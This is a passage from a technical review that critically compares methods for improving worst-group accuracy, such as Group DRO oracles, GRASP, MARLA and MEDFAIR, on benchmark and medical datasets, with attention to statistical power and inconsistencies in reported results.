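| CelebA | 89.8 ± 1.3% | 88.5 ± 1.2% | 90.0 ± 0.9% | 88.7 ± 1.5% |
| MultiNLI | 76.6 ± 0.7% | 76.6 ± 0.4% | 78.9 ± 0.9% | 77.5 ± 1.2% |
| CivilComments | 69.9 ± 2.0% | 69.1 ± 1.5% | 73.6 ± 1.8% | 69.1 ± 0.8% |

SSA and its oracle perform too similarly to tell which is better. Nam and colleagues report that SSA closed 98.8% of the gap on Waterbirds and 100% on CelebA. The CelebA figure is capped, and the formula gives 103%. The cap obscures that SSA scored higher than the oracle, which was meant to be the upper bound.

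PG-DRO beat the oracle on all four benchmarks, but only its 4.5-point lead on CivilComments is large compared with the variation between runs. That lead is about four standard errors, while the others are below two. On CivilComments, as in the comparison with JTT, the oracle trained on coarser groups than the test uses, so it was not guaranteed to do best on the test's groups.

The case for probabilities is stronger when the alternative is a predicted label. Suppose a predictor thinks a photograph is 55% likely to have a land background. Labeling it "land" has a 45% chance of being wrong, and treats it the same as a photograph that is 99% likely to have a land background. With the same kind of predictor, Ghosal and Li found that probabilities scored 1.7 to 3.0 points higher than definite labels on Waterbirds and up to 1.9 points higher on CelebA. Some of the scores for definite labels are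 identical to those for SSA, so some of these comparisons may be between results from different code.

It is less clear why probabilities should beat true labels. Each Waterbirds image was made by pasting a bird onto a background whose category was known. A probability can add information if the category is too crude, for example when a "land" photograph includes a lake. But a developer with all the true labels could also use them to train a predictor and then run PG-DRO, which would give a better upper bound than ordinary Group DRO.

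### Clustering and mislabelled examples

*Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) introduces GRASP, a method that needs no group labels, even for validation. GRASP trains an ERM model and calculates the gradient of the loss for each example, which indicates how that example would shift the model's parameters. It then clusters the gradients within each class, discards isolated examples as outliers and runs Group DRO on the clusters.

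For logistic regression, the gradient for an example with inputs $x$, outcome $y$ and predicted probability $\hat{p}$ is

$$(\hat{p}-y)\begin{bmatrix}x\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

When the model is confident and right, $\hat{p}-y$ is near zero, so most majority examples shrink toward zero and form one cluster. Misclassified examples don't shrink, so a minority group that the model gets wrong forms a second cluster, while a stray mislabelled example tends to be isolated.

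Errors in the recorded outcomes can make Group DRO put more weight on the wrong group, even when the group labels are perfect. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 for everyone in group 1, but 5% of that group's recorded outcomes are wrong. The average loss in group 1 is about 0.24, nearly all of it from the recording errors. In group 2, the recorded outcomes are all correct and the model gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. Group DRO would put more weight on group 1, even though the model's predictions for that group are already nearly perfect.

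Zeng and colleagues added outliers to two datasets. They flipped 5% of the outcomes in a synthetic dataset. In Waterbirds, they flipped 2% of the outcomes and distorted another 3% of the images. Their oracle, Group DRO, had true group labels in both training and validation.

| Dataset | ERM | GRASP | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, clean | 66.7% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Synthetic, with outliers | 53.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
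| Waterbirds, clean | 60.8% | 68.5% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, with outliers | 52.5% | 68.0% | 85.5% |
| COMPAS | 47.1% | 47.4% | 46.3% |
| CivilComments | 46.6% | 68.0% | 69.4% |

If outliers were what held the oracle back, GRASP should have gained on it when they were added. On the synthetic data the opposite happened: GRASP won without outliers and tied with them. On Waterbirds, the outliers cost the oracle about a point and left it far ahead. (GRASP's score there is doubtful, because both its worst-group and average accuracy match the CivilComments results to four digits.)

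Neither of GRASP's two wins over the oracle is convincing. The worst-group scores on the synthetic data are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that the worst group had 15 test examples and that GRASP won by one example. COMPAS has 12 groups and about 1,440 test cases, so in a group of average size, GRASP's lead of 1.2 points is one or two people. ERM also beat the oracle on COMPAS, and all three models did worse than a coin toss in their worst group. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the recorded groups in COMPAS may be noisy, which is possible, but chance could also explain a difference this small.

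How well a method recovered the true groups was also a poor guide to its worst-group accuracy. On clean Waterbirds, GRASP's clusters agreed with the true groups far better than those of another method, EIIL (0.75 against 0.01, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but EIIL had the higher worst-group accuracy, 69.2%.

### Why the same oracle gets different scores

Researchers have reported very different scores for Group DRO with true labels on Waterbirds.

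| Study | ERM | Group DRO with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Ghosal and Li | 63.2% | 90.7% |
| Nam and colleagues | 72.6% | 89.2% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 60.8% | 86.7% |
| Lokhande and colleagues | 60% | 83% |

JTT, which trains twice, scored 86.7% in 2021. That is nearly four points higher than the last oracle in the table, level with the one above it and almost five points lower than the first. A researcher who copies one side of the comparison from an older paper can therefore get any of these results without training a better model. The ERM score in the third row, for example, comes from the paper that introduced JTT.

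Part of the spread comes from the models. Zeng and colleagues trained only a logistic regression on fixed image features for Waterbirds, whereas the others trained a whole network. Lokhande and colleagues drew training batches at random, without balancing the groups, and shortlisted settings by overall accuracy before looking at the minority group. Shortlisting this way can discard the settings that suit an oracle best, because Group DRO often lowers average accuracy somewhat while raising accuracy on the worst group.

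Tuning can change a score by more than the gap between methods. On Waterbirds, Ghosal and Li gained 5.1 points by raising $C$ from 0 to 2, while PG-DRO's lead over the oracle was 0.3 points. Early stopping made an even larger difference to Group DRO on CelebA. An oracle run with ERM's settings, or tuned with a smaller search than the new method, may score lower for that reason alone.

Three runs are also too few to show that a one-point lead is real. Suppose five new methods are as good as the oracle, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, roughly the value on CelebA. With three runs each, the best of the five will score about 0.8 points above the oracle on average. A paper that highlights the best method in each column will therefore highlight some methods that lead only by chance.

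### Group labels that enter by another route

SSA and PG-DRO, like JTT, rely on group labels in the validation set. They learn to predict groups from these labels and then use the same labels to choose between models. This saves a great deal of annotation, but their results don't show that a developer can do without group labels.

Zeng and colleagues found that choosing settings with true validation group labels instead of estimated ones raised worst-group accuracy on clean Waterbirds from 68.5% to 72.7% for GRASP and from 75.2% to 80.5% for the clustering method GEORGE. Those gains are larger than most reported leads over an oracle.

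Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, reached a similar view by comparing elaborate methods with simply balancing the classes or groups. The simple methods performed about as well, and they concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. If so, when both methods in a comparison have group labels for validation, the "label-free" method already has the more valuable part of the information.

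A developer with no group labels can choose a model by its worst-class accuracy, which requires only outcome labels. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this surprisingly effective in SubpopBench, a benchmark of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets for which they trained over 10,000 models. It probably works because the group a model does worst on often belongs to the class it does worst on. On CelebA, a model that detects more blond hair in general is likely to detect more of it in men. But worst-class accuracy can hide failures in a small group. Men make up about 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training data, so a model could misclassify every blond man and still be right for about 94% of the class.

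Group information can also come from a pretrained model. In one version of PG-DRO, Ghosal and Li used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, to estimate each image's background or each person's gender from a written description of the categories. Worst-group accuracy was 89.4% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, close to the oracle's 90.7% and 88.7%. Nobody had to label the groups by hand, but the developer had to know which attribute to ask about, and CLIP had to recognise it. CLIP identified the background correctly for 84% of waterbirds on land, the rarest group.

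### A 2026 test with very little data

The benchmarks from 2022 and 2023 usually have enough validation examples to measure every group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested datasets that have too few. Most had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with a shortcut that held for 98% of at least one class, which left each minority group with eight training images and two validation images. "Symmetric" datasets had two such groups and "asymmetric" ones had one.

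The study ran Group DRO once with true group labels and once with labels from SpRAy, a technique that clusters images by which parts influenced the model's decision. It also tested CFKD, which uses no group labels directly. CFKD edits an image until the model changes its prediction, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original class. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the datasets where SpRAy produced usable labels.

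| Dataset | Before correction | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 50.3% | 49.0% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 58.8% | 56.0% | 78.0% |
| CelebA smiles, symmetric | 7.3% | 4.8% | 40.8% | 51.2% |
| Tissue slides, asymmetric | 42.1% | 75.6% | 38.6% | 36.2% |
| Ovarian follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 59.3% | 66.7% |

On the smile-recognition task, where the shortcut was a watermark, Group DRO did 36 points better with estimated labels than with true ones, even though the estimated labels were poor. Only six of the 30 images that SpRAy placed in one of the minority groups belonged there.

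Delzer and Bender blame the tiny validation groups for such reversals. They chose models by average accuracy across the groups, and a group with two images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that guesses has a 25% chance of scoring 100% on a minority group, while a model that is right 80% of the time has a 36% chance of getting at least one image wrong. Choosing among many such models is therefore close to random, and accurate training labels don't help the developer choose better.

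Group DRO also had a poor starting point. To treat all the methods alike, Delzer and Bender applied it to models that had already learned the shortcut, instead of training from scratch. Most of those models already classified every training image correctly, so Group DRO had almost no training errors to correct, as on CelebA without early stopping. RR-ClArC, which used the true labels to penalise the model for responding to the shortcut, had a higher average group accuracy than Group DRO on eight of the nine datasets. The labels therefore contained useful information that Group DRO did not use.

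CFKD also had a higher average group accuracy than Group DRO on eight of the nine datasets, and it beat RR-ClArC on seven. CFKD doesn't use group labels, but its teacher was a model trained on data in which all the groups were equally large, which Delzer and Bender used as a stand-in for a human expert. The comparison with Group DRO therefore tests the upper bound against a model that also had privileged information, through its teacher rather than through group labels. If a doctor can reliably judge the edited images, CFKD may still be a good choice for a hospital that has no group labels.

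## Studies on patient data that train with demographic labels

A model trained with true group labels (an oracle) can serve as an upper bound only if it does better than ordinary training (ERM), and on patient data it often doesn't. Several retrospective studies have trained models with each patient's recorded sex, age or race and obtained about the same worst-group scores as ERM. In such cases, the share of the gap between ERM and the oracle that another method closes means little, because the gap is close to zero or negative.

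### Eleven algorithms on medical images

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) ran the first broad comparison of this kind for medical images, *MEDFAIR*. They trained over 7,000 models to compare 11 algorithms on ten public datasets, which include chest X-rays, skin photographs, eye images and scans of the heart, lungs and brain. The groups were defined by age, sex, race or skin type, one attribute at a time. Eight of the algorithms, including resampling, Group DRO and several that try to remove demographic information from the model's internal features, use these labels in training. The other three are ERM and two general-purpose methods, SAM and SWAD. SWAD averages the model's weights over many training steps, which tends to make the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

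The main measures were AUROC in the worst-off group, the gap in AUROC between groups, and overall AUROC. Most of the tests used held-out images from the training source.

AUROC varies a lot between tasks, so Zong and colleagues compared ranks. They ranked the algorithms from 1 to 11 on each combination of dataset and attribute, then averaged each algorithm's ranks. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce if all the algorithms were equally good. If they do, the Nemenyi test identifies which pairs differ. With $k$ algorithms and $N$ combinations, two average ranks must be at least this far apart:

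$$\text{CD}=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

For 11 algorithms and a 5% significance level, $q$ is about 3.22. There are 20 combinations across the ten datasets, so the critical difference is about 3.4 places.

No algorithm was significantly better than ERM on any of the three measures. SWAD, which uses no demographic labels, had the best average rank for worst-group and overall AUROC, ahead of Group DRO and every other method that trains with them.

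These results are good evidence against a large and consistent benefit from training on demographic labels, but weaker evidence against a modest one, since a method that ranked three places above ERM on average would not have passed the test. Ranks also don't reflect the size of a difference, so a gain of 0.001 counts as much as a gain of 0.1. Five of the ten datasets have 550 images or fewer (one has 110 brain scans), so many of the worst-group scores must be very rough.

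ERM also benefited somewhat from the labels, because Zong and colleagues chose the settings for every algorithm by worst-group AUROC on validation data, considering only models that no other model beat in every group. In a comparison of three selection rules for ERM alone, this rule had an average rank of about 1.5 for worst-group AUROC, against about 2.5 for choosing by overall performance. This difference was significant, but the accompanying drop in overall AUROC was not. Demographic labels therefore helped more in choosing a model than in training one, as Idrissi and colleagues had found on the standard benchmarks.

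Zong and colleagues suggest that the algorithms failed because each addresses one cause of bias, while real datasets have several. For instance, sex labels could do little about the planted pacemaker shortcut in CheXpert.

### Hospital records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, ran a similar comparison on health records. The data covered 212,140 patients from Stanford's hospitals, and 21,139 and 30,680 from the intensive-care databases MIMIC-III and eICU. The models predicted death in hospital and, for the Stanford patients, also long stays and readmission within 30 days. The researchers compared ERM on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, model selection by worst-group performance, and five versions of Group DRO. They tested each model on a held-out quarter of the database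 it was trained on.

With few exceptions, ERM did best overall and in every group. Most of the exceptions were small improvements in calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. For example, balanced sampling reduced the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to 0.0030. A study with this many comparisons will also produce some apparent improvements by chance.

For the Stanford patients, however, the comparison was not between models with labels and models without them. Race, ethnicity, sex and age were among the inputs, so ERM had the true labels both in training and at prediction. Suppose a model is flexible enough to treat each group separately. With $\pi_g$ for the share of group $g$, ERM's objective then splits into one problem per group:

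$$\min_h\sum_g \pi_g R_g(h)=\sum_g \pi_g\min_{h_g}R_g(h_g)$$

Given enough data, ERM reaches the lowest possible risk in every group at once, so Group DRO can only match it. Because theory predicts this tie, the result isn't evidence against using the oracle as an upper bound on models that lack the labels.

Group DRO with age groups did worse than ERM, especially for younger patients. The loss function is a likely reason. In the Stanford data, 0.69% of patients under 30 died in hospital, compared with 4.08% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that predicted its group's death rate for every patient would have a cross-entropy loss of 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older one. Group DRO therefore keeps putting more weight on the oldest patients, even if it can't reduce their loss much. Of the five versions Pfohl and colleagues tried, the one that subtracts this baseline from each group's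 loss harmed younger patients the least.

Separate tuning might also have strengthened these oracles, because Pfohl and colleagues reused the network size and learning rate that suited ERM. Some groups were also so small that a real improvement of several points could easily go unnoticed. About 170 of the patients under 30 died, which leaves about 40 deaths in the test set, and the 95% confidence interval for this group's AUROC ran from 0.64 to 0.80. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that helping a poorly served group may require more data from its patients or more informative inputs.

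### Image clusters in place of demographic groups

If demographic labels add little, other groups might work better. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted medical images into clusters by appearance, then gave existing fairness methods the clusters in place of sex, age or skin type. They formed the clusters from the internal features of a trained network and chose the number of clusters with a standard statistical criterion. They used two collections of skin images (HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k) and one of mammograms (CMMD), and tested each model on held-out images from the same collection but not on images from an external site.

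The table gives AUROC in the worst demographic group and the gap between the best and worst groups, averaged over seven ways of dividing the patients.

| Method | Worst group, trained on demographics | Worst group, trained on clusters | Gap, trained on demographics | Gap, trained on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 0.8340 | 0.8418 | 0.0905 | 0.0843 |
| FIS | 0.8212 | 0.8266 | 0.1019 | 0.0967 |
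| FaMI | 0.8113 | 0.8106 | 0.0953 | 0.1061 |
| FEBS | 0.8246 | 0.8369 | 0.0940 | 0.0929 |
| FairCLIP-OT | 0.8083 | 0.8127 | 0.1012 | 0.0963 |
| FairDi | 0.8511 | 0.8686 | 0.0824 | 0.0666 |

ERM scored 0.8213 with a gap of 0.1053. Three methods that used demographic labels, FIS, FaMI and FairCLIP-OT, had lower worst-group scores than ERM, and a fourth, FEBS, scored only 0.003 higher. Beating one of these four is therefore weak evidence that a method has reached an upper bound.

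FairDi is a stronger reference. It trains a specialist model for each group, then a single model to imitate them. Trained with true demographic labels, it had by far the best worst-group score of the label-trained methods. Replacing the labels with clusters raised that score by 0.0175 and reduced the gap by about a fifth. With FaMI, which tries to remove group information from the internal features, clusters widened the gap.

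The table does not show how much scores vary between runs, but the SWAD row allows a rough check. SWAD's training has no term for groups, so changing the groups should not affect its scores, yet its worst-group score rose by 0.0078. Either this version of SWAD uses the groups somewhere, perhaps in choosing a model, or scores can differ this much even when a method ignores the groups. FairDi's gain is only about twice as large. The averages also depend mainly on HAM10000, which supplies five of the seven ways of dividing patients and has only about 995 test images.

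Masroor and colleagues also used the Friedman and Nemenyi tests, and FairDi with clusters ranked first on nearly every measure. But with 13 versions of the methods and seven ways of dividing patients, two versions' average ranks must differ by about seven places (the critical difference) for the Nemenyi test to separate them. The test could therefore hardly separate the two versions of FairDi if both ranked near the top.

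Models trained with clusters outperformed label-trained models by the most for combinations of sex and age, which suggests that small groups hurt the label-trained models' performance. Dividing HAM10000 by sex and four age bands gives eight groups, some with too few patients to estimate the loss reliably.

### A lemma that the clusters don't satisfy

Masroor and colleagues also support training on clusters with a lemma that amounts to the mixture guarantee with clusters in place of groups. If every demographic group is a union of whole clusters, no group's average loss can exceed the worst cluster's, so reducing the worst cluster's loss lowers the limit on every group's average loss.

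The lemma is correct, but it covers women only if every cluster is entirely female or entirely male, and the paper's description of the HAM10000 clusters shows that none is.

| Cluster | Malignant | Women | Over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 51% | 21% |
| 1 | 19% | 61% | 30% |
| 2 | 3% | 54% | 26% |
| 3 | 27% | 55% | 45% |
| 4 | 36% | 36% | 65% |
| 5 | 14% | 41% | 44% |
| 6 | 66% | 30% | 76% |

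In a hypothetical example, two clusters are each half women and half men, and in both the average loss is 0.3 for women and 0.1 for men. Both clusters have an average loss of 0.2, so comparing them shows no gap to correct, even though women's loss is above the supposed limit.

A weaker limit still holds. Losses can't be negative, so the total loss among women is at most the total among all patients, and women's average loss is at most the worst cluster's loss divided by women's share of the patients. If women are half the patients, the limit is twice the worst cluster's loss. For a group that makes up a tenth of patients, it is ten times. This is too loose to explain the results, which are also for AUROC on new images rather than training loss.

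The clusters differ much more in malignancy than in sex, probably because they come from a network trained to diagnose. Training on them may help by directing attention to difficult cases, which occur in every demographic group. Adding demographic attributes to the clustering made nearly all the HAM10000 results worse, which fits this explanation without proving it.

### A label-free method on three clinical datasets

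*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* compares MARLA, a method that does not use group labels, with Group DRO on clinical data. MARLA starts from an ERM model trained on 80% of the training set. It weights each patient in the other 20% by $\exp(\gamma(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to the correct outcome and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to emphasise likely errors. It then finds the few directions in the model's internal features along which the weighted patients vary most, and learns a correction to the model's output that uses only those directions.

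The three datasets are GRACE, a registry of 22,404 patients with acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related conditions) in 15 countries; MIMIC-IV, with 431,231 patients from a Boston hospital; and CheXpert. The test patients came from the same source as the training patients. The researchers chose settings with no group labels, one attribute known, or all the test groups known. MARLA never trains on group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with a dash where the paper reports no result for Group DRO.

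| Dataset | Known groups | ERM | MARLA | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | None | 93.3% | 94.2% | – |
| GRACE | Age only | 91.1% | 92.6% | – |
| GRACE | Sex only | 93.3% | 95.0% | – |
| GRACE | Age and sex | 93.3% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | None | 72.1% | 78.2% | – |
| MIMIC-IV | Race only | 72.1% | 78.5% | – |
| MIMIC-IV | Sex only | 72.1% | 79.1% | – |
| MIMIC-IV | Race and sex | 72.1% | 79.0% | 76.2% |
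| CheXpert | None | 41.7% | 75.3% | – |
| CheXpert | Race only | 41.7% | 73.4% | 69.6% |
| CheXpert | Sex only | 41.7% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| CheXpert | Race and sex | 41.7% | 75.2% | 74.5% |

MARLA beat the label-trained oracle on all three datasets, but for different reasons.

On GRACE, accuracy is a poor measure. Only 3.9% of the test patients died, so a model that predicts survival for everyone is 96.1% accurate, which is higher than the average accuracy of ERM (95.1%) or of MARLA without group knowledge (95.8%). MARLA's gain of 0.9 points in the worst group is also smaller than the standard deviation across its own runs (1.6).

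In the appendix, ERM had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, and detected 2.3% of deaths, while MARLA had an AUROC of 0.86 and detected 78%. But ERM had the higher worst-group accuracy there (92.5%, compared with 81.6% for MARLA), whereas MARLA's was higher in the main results, so the two analyses must have used different models or decision thresholds. MARLA's appendix figures also conflict with each other. Balanced accuracy should be the mean of sensitivity (78.1%) and specificity (91.3%), which is 84.7%, but the paper gives 77.1%.

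MARLA did much better than this ERM model, but so did simply resampling the data to balance deaths and survivals, which raised AUROC to 0.83 without group labels. The main problem on GRACE was that deaths are rare.

On GRACE, Group DRO had a lower accuracy than ERM, and the share-of-the-gap formula gives MARLA a score of −68%. The oracle may have been weak, or Group DRO may have detected more deaths but raised more false alarms, which would reduce accuracy. The paper gives no AUROC or sensitivity for Group DRO, so its result on GRACE can't be used as an upper bound.

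The MIMIC-IV result is stronger. MARLA's 6.1-point gain over ERM without group knowledge is much larger than the variation between runs, and its AUROC was also higher (0.72 against 0.63). ERM was again a poor baseline. Its average accuracy of 80.0% equals the share of test patients who did not return to hospital within 30 days, so it may have predicted that no patient would return.

When all groups were known for tuning, MARLA beat Group DRO by 2.8 points on MIMIC-IV, several times the uncertainty from three runs. This is the clearest case in these studies of a model trained without demographic labels beating one trained with them, although MARLA did use group labels to choose its settings. Without labels for tuning, its lead was 2.0 points, and its scores varied enough between runs that the lead could be chance. Group DRO's average accuracy of 79.3% was also slightly below what a model would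 get by predicting that nobody returns. MARLA beat this particular oracle, but a better-trained one might have scored higher.

On CheXpert, group labels made almost no difference. CRT, which retrains the final layer of an ERM model with the two classes balanced, reached 74.6% without group information, while Group DRO, which trains with group labels, reached 74.5%. Nearly all of the improvement over ERM's 41.7% therefore came from correcting the class imbalance. MARLA scored 0.7 points higher than Group DRO but slightly lower than LISA, another label-trained method, which reached 75.6%. MARLA therefore did not pass the upper bound if the best label-trained model is used to set it.

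The same comparison includes several non-medical benchmarks. It lists Group DRO at 77.7% on CivilComments and 69.9% on MultiNLI, the reverse of the figures in the 2021 paper that introduced JTT. With the order corrected, MARLA scores three points above the Group DRO oracle on CivilComments and about eight below it on MultiNLI.

### When only some groups are known

The CheXpert results also bear on Proposition 3.3, which says that leaving a group out of Group DRO can harm that group. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.9 points lower with only race labels than with race and sex. The paper attributes such drops to incomplete groups. However, the score with race labels had a standard deviation of 7.6 points over three runs, so the drop is close to one standard error. The researchers also tried only one setting for Group DRO in this experiment, compared with ten for MARLA.

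Even with incomplete labels, Group DRO was 28 points better than ERM. Its training groups combined race with the diagnosis, so they still corrected the class imbalance.

The paper does find harm in simulated data. Its simulation has one to four known groups and an unknown group, where the useful shortcut is the reverse of that in the known groups. Group DRO was 6 to 40 points less accurate than ERM on the unknown group in all 12 reported settings. But Group DRO gave the unknown group's examples no weight, while ERM trained on them. A hospital with race labels but no sex labels can still train on women, because every woman belongs to a racial group. The simulation is closer to a hospital that drops patients whose race is missing from the records, for which the result is a serious warning.

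### Tests on data from another source

The Pfohl, Masroor and MARLA studies all tested models on data from the training source. MEDFAIR also tested models across sources, using two pairs of datasets. One pair was CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and the other consisted of brain scans from MRI machines with different field strengths. Zong and colleagues selected each model using data from its training source, then tested it unchanged on the other source in the pair. No algorithm was significantly better than ERM, and some that had ranked above ERM on the original source ranked below it on the new one.

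This test had little power. If it covered both directions and every attribute that the paired datasets share, there were ten combinations, and average ranks had to differ by 4.8 places out of 11 to be significantly different. If ERM's average rank was 6, another algorithm would have needed an average rank of about 1.2 to be significantly better. The result therefore does not rule out a useful benefit from group labels, though Yang and colleagues later found on X-rays that fairness achieved on the source data did not carry over to other hospitals.

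Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, added synthetic images to the training data instead of reweighting the real ones. In their 2023 preprint, they trained a diffusion model, which generates images from random noise, to produce images for a given diagnosis or for a given diagnosis and sex. They then trained an ordinary classifier on a mixture of real and generated images. Dermatologists judged about half of the synthetic skin images good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis matched the intended condition for 56% of the generated images, similar to their 54% accuracy on real ones.

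The chest X-ray models were trained on CheXpert and tested on images from the US National Institutes of Health. On the NIH images, average AUROC rose by 5.2% and the gap between women and men fell by 44.6%. The generator received only the diagnosis, so this improvement in fairness required no sex labels. The X-ray comparison included no model trained with sex labels, so it doesn't test whether such a model is an upper bound.

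In their skin-image experiment, Ktena and colleagues trained on American patients and limited the under-represented sex to at most 100 images. Using sex labels to repeat those images more often (oversampling) slightly reduced the fairness gap. Using the same labels to generate new images helped far more. On an Australian dataset, it raised sensitivity for high-risk conditions by 63.5% over the baseline and made the gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller. A study that used oversampling as its upper bound would therefore have set that bound much too low.

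Besides the sex labels, the generator had the advantage of training on unlabelled images from the Australian and Colombian test sources, which the baseline classifier was not trained on. A generator that received only the diagnosis also improved both measures in Australia, so the sex labels can't account for the whole gain.

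## Oracles that have seen the hospital where the model is tested

A developer can't tell from one hospital's group labels how the next hospital will differ. Some studies therefore compare models with a selection oracle, which uses the new hospital's data to choose among existing models, or a target oracle, which is trained on that data.

The chest X-ray study by Yang and colleagues relies on a selection oracle. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, with 216 models for each pairing of a task with a way of grouping patients. The four tasks were no finding, effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and the four groupings were age, race, sex, and race combined with sex. Each set of 216 came from six algorithms, with 12 settings per algorithm and three runs per setting.

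The algorithms were ERM, resampling, Group DRO, DANN, CDANN and a method that averages a model's weights over the course of training. DANN trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the main network's internal features, and penalises the main network when the prediction is right. CDANN does the same but takes the diagnosis into account.

### Fairness in Boston and elsewhere

On Boston test images, the rate of missed cardiomegaly under ERM differed by 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Group DRO and DANN, which train with group labels, produced models that closed this gap with a similar AUROC. On the "no finding" task, however, models with smaller gaps in the false-positive rate tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.85 depending on the grouping.

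Yang and colleagues then tested the models on images from five other collections: CheXpert, NIH and SIIM from the United States, PadChest from Spain and VinDr from Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness did not transfer reliably. For effusion, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax, with patients grouped by both race and sex, it was −0.50, so the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 pairings of task and grouping, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

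Pneumothorax is rare in two of the external collections, so noisy measurements may explain some of the weak correlations. But random noise only moves a correlation towards zero, so it is a poor explanation for a clearly negative one.

### Where the new gap comes from

Yang and colleagues split the gap at a new hospital into the old gap and the change in each group's error rate. If $G$ is women's error rate minus men's, and Δ is the change in a rate between hospitals, then

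$$G_{\text{new}}=G_{\text{old}}+\Delta_{\text{women}}-\Delta_{\text{men}}$$

This is true by arithmetic for any model. The printed figures for the "no finding" classifier that moved from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR don't add up, however. The paper gives the old gap as −0.1 points and the new one as 3.2, but −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 is 3.0. With an old gap of +0.1, the sum is 3.2. Rounding could explain the mismatch only if it had shifted all four figures by the maximum amount, so a reversed sign is more likely. The preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), has the same figures.

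Whichever sign the new gap has, nearly all of it came from the move between hospitals. A training oracle with perfect sex labels from CheXpert would have had almost no gap to correct.

The formula shows which group's errors increased but not why. A change in prevalence alone would not explain the increase, because it leaves a fixed model's false-positive rate unchanged. One possible cause is the decision threshold. Yang and colleagues chose a threshold "separately for each dataset" to maximise F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. If they also did this for the external datasets, the new threshold may have contributed to the gap, and every model in the study had some information from the new hospital.

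### Choosing a model without the new hospital's data

Yang and colleagues compared eight rules that a developer with data from only one hospital could use to choose among 216 models. They first excluded models whose AUROC on the source data was more than 5% below that of the best ERM model, which prevented the rules from selecting a model that was equally bad for everyone.

Each rule's score was the external gap of the model it chose, minus the smallest external gap the selection oracle found. Yang and colleagues averaged the scores over 42 settings. That total is consistent with 16 settings for CheXpert, which includes race; eight each for NIH, PadChest and VinDr, which have only age and sex; and two for SIIM, which covers only pneumothorax.

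Two selection rules came closer to the oracle than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the source data. Both favoured models whose internal features carried little information about the patient's group. Yang and colleagues measured this by freezing each model and training a logistic regression to predict the group from its features. One rule chose the model for which this regression had the lowest accuracy, and the other chose the model for which it had the lowest AUROC. Among the algorithms they compared, DANN had the smallest average external gap. Both rules and DANN need group labels from the source, but use them to remove information about the group rather than to equalise error rates.

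This makes sense if the models were using demographics as a clue to disease. A model that treats old age as a sign of cardiomegaly will make different mistakes at a hospital where age and cardiomegaly are less closely linked. Removing information about age would not help with a disease that looks different on another scanner.

The reported p-values (10⁻⁹⁴ for the better of the two rules and 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN against ERM) overstate the evidence. Yang and colleagues used a rank-sum test, which can't give a value below 10⁻²⁵ when it compares 42 settings with 42 others. They must have applied it to their 1,000 bootstrap resamples (random redraws of the same data), and drawing more resamples would make the p-values smaller without adding evidence. All the models compared were also trained on data from one hospital, so the best rule could be different for models trained elsewhere.

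### Why a selection oracle looks too good

Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 5 points at the new hospital, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest measured gap is about

$$5-2.5\times 2=0$$

If gaps in either direction count as unfair, the oracle picks the model whose measured gap is closest to zero, on average about half a point. That model looks almost perfectly fair, although every model has the same true gap of 5 points. A developer who chose without the new data would appear to have done about 4.5 points worse, although no other choice would have been fairer. With ten models, the smallest measured gap would be about 2 points.

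Errors are usually not independent, because all the models are tested on the same patients. An unusual group of patients shifts every model's gap in the same direction, which doesn't favour one model over another. If three quarters of the error variance were shared, the smallest of 100 measured gaps would be about 2.5 points, which is still half the true value.

The solution is to choose the model on some of the new hospital's patients and measure its gap on the rest. In the example, the second measurement would average about 5 points. Yang and colleagues don't describe doing this. They say the oracle "directly chooses the model with the smallest OOD fairness gap", and they appear to use that same measured gap as the reference. If so, they overstate how far each rule falls short of the best available model. This doesn't affect the ranking of the eight rules, because they are all compared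 with the same oracle in each setting.

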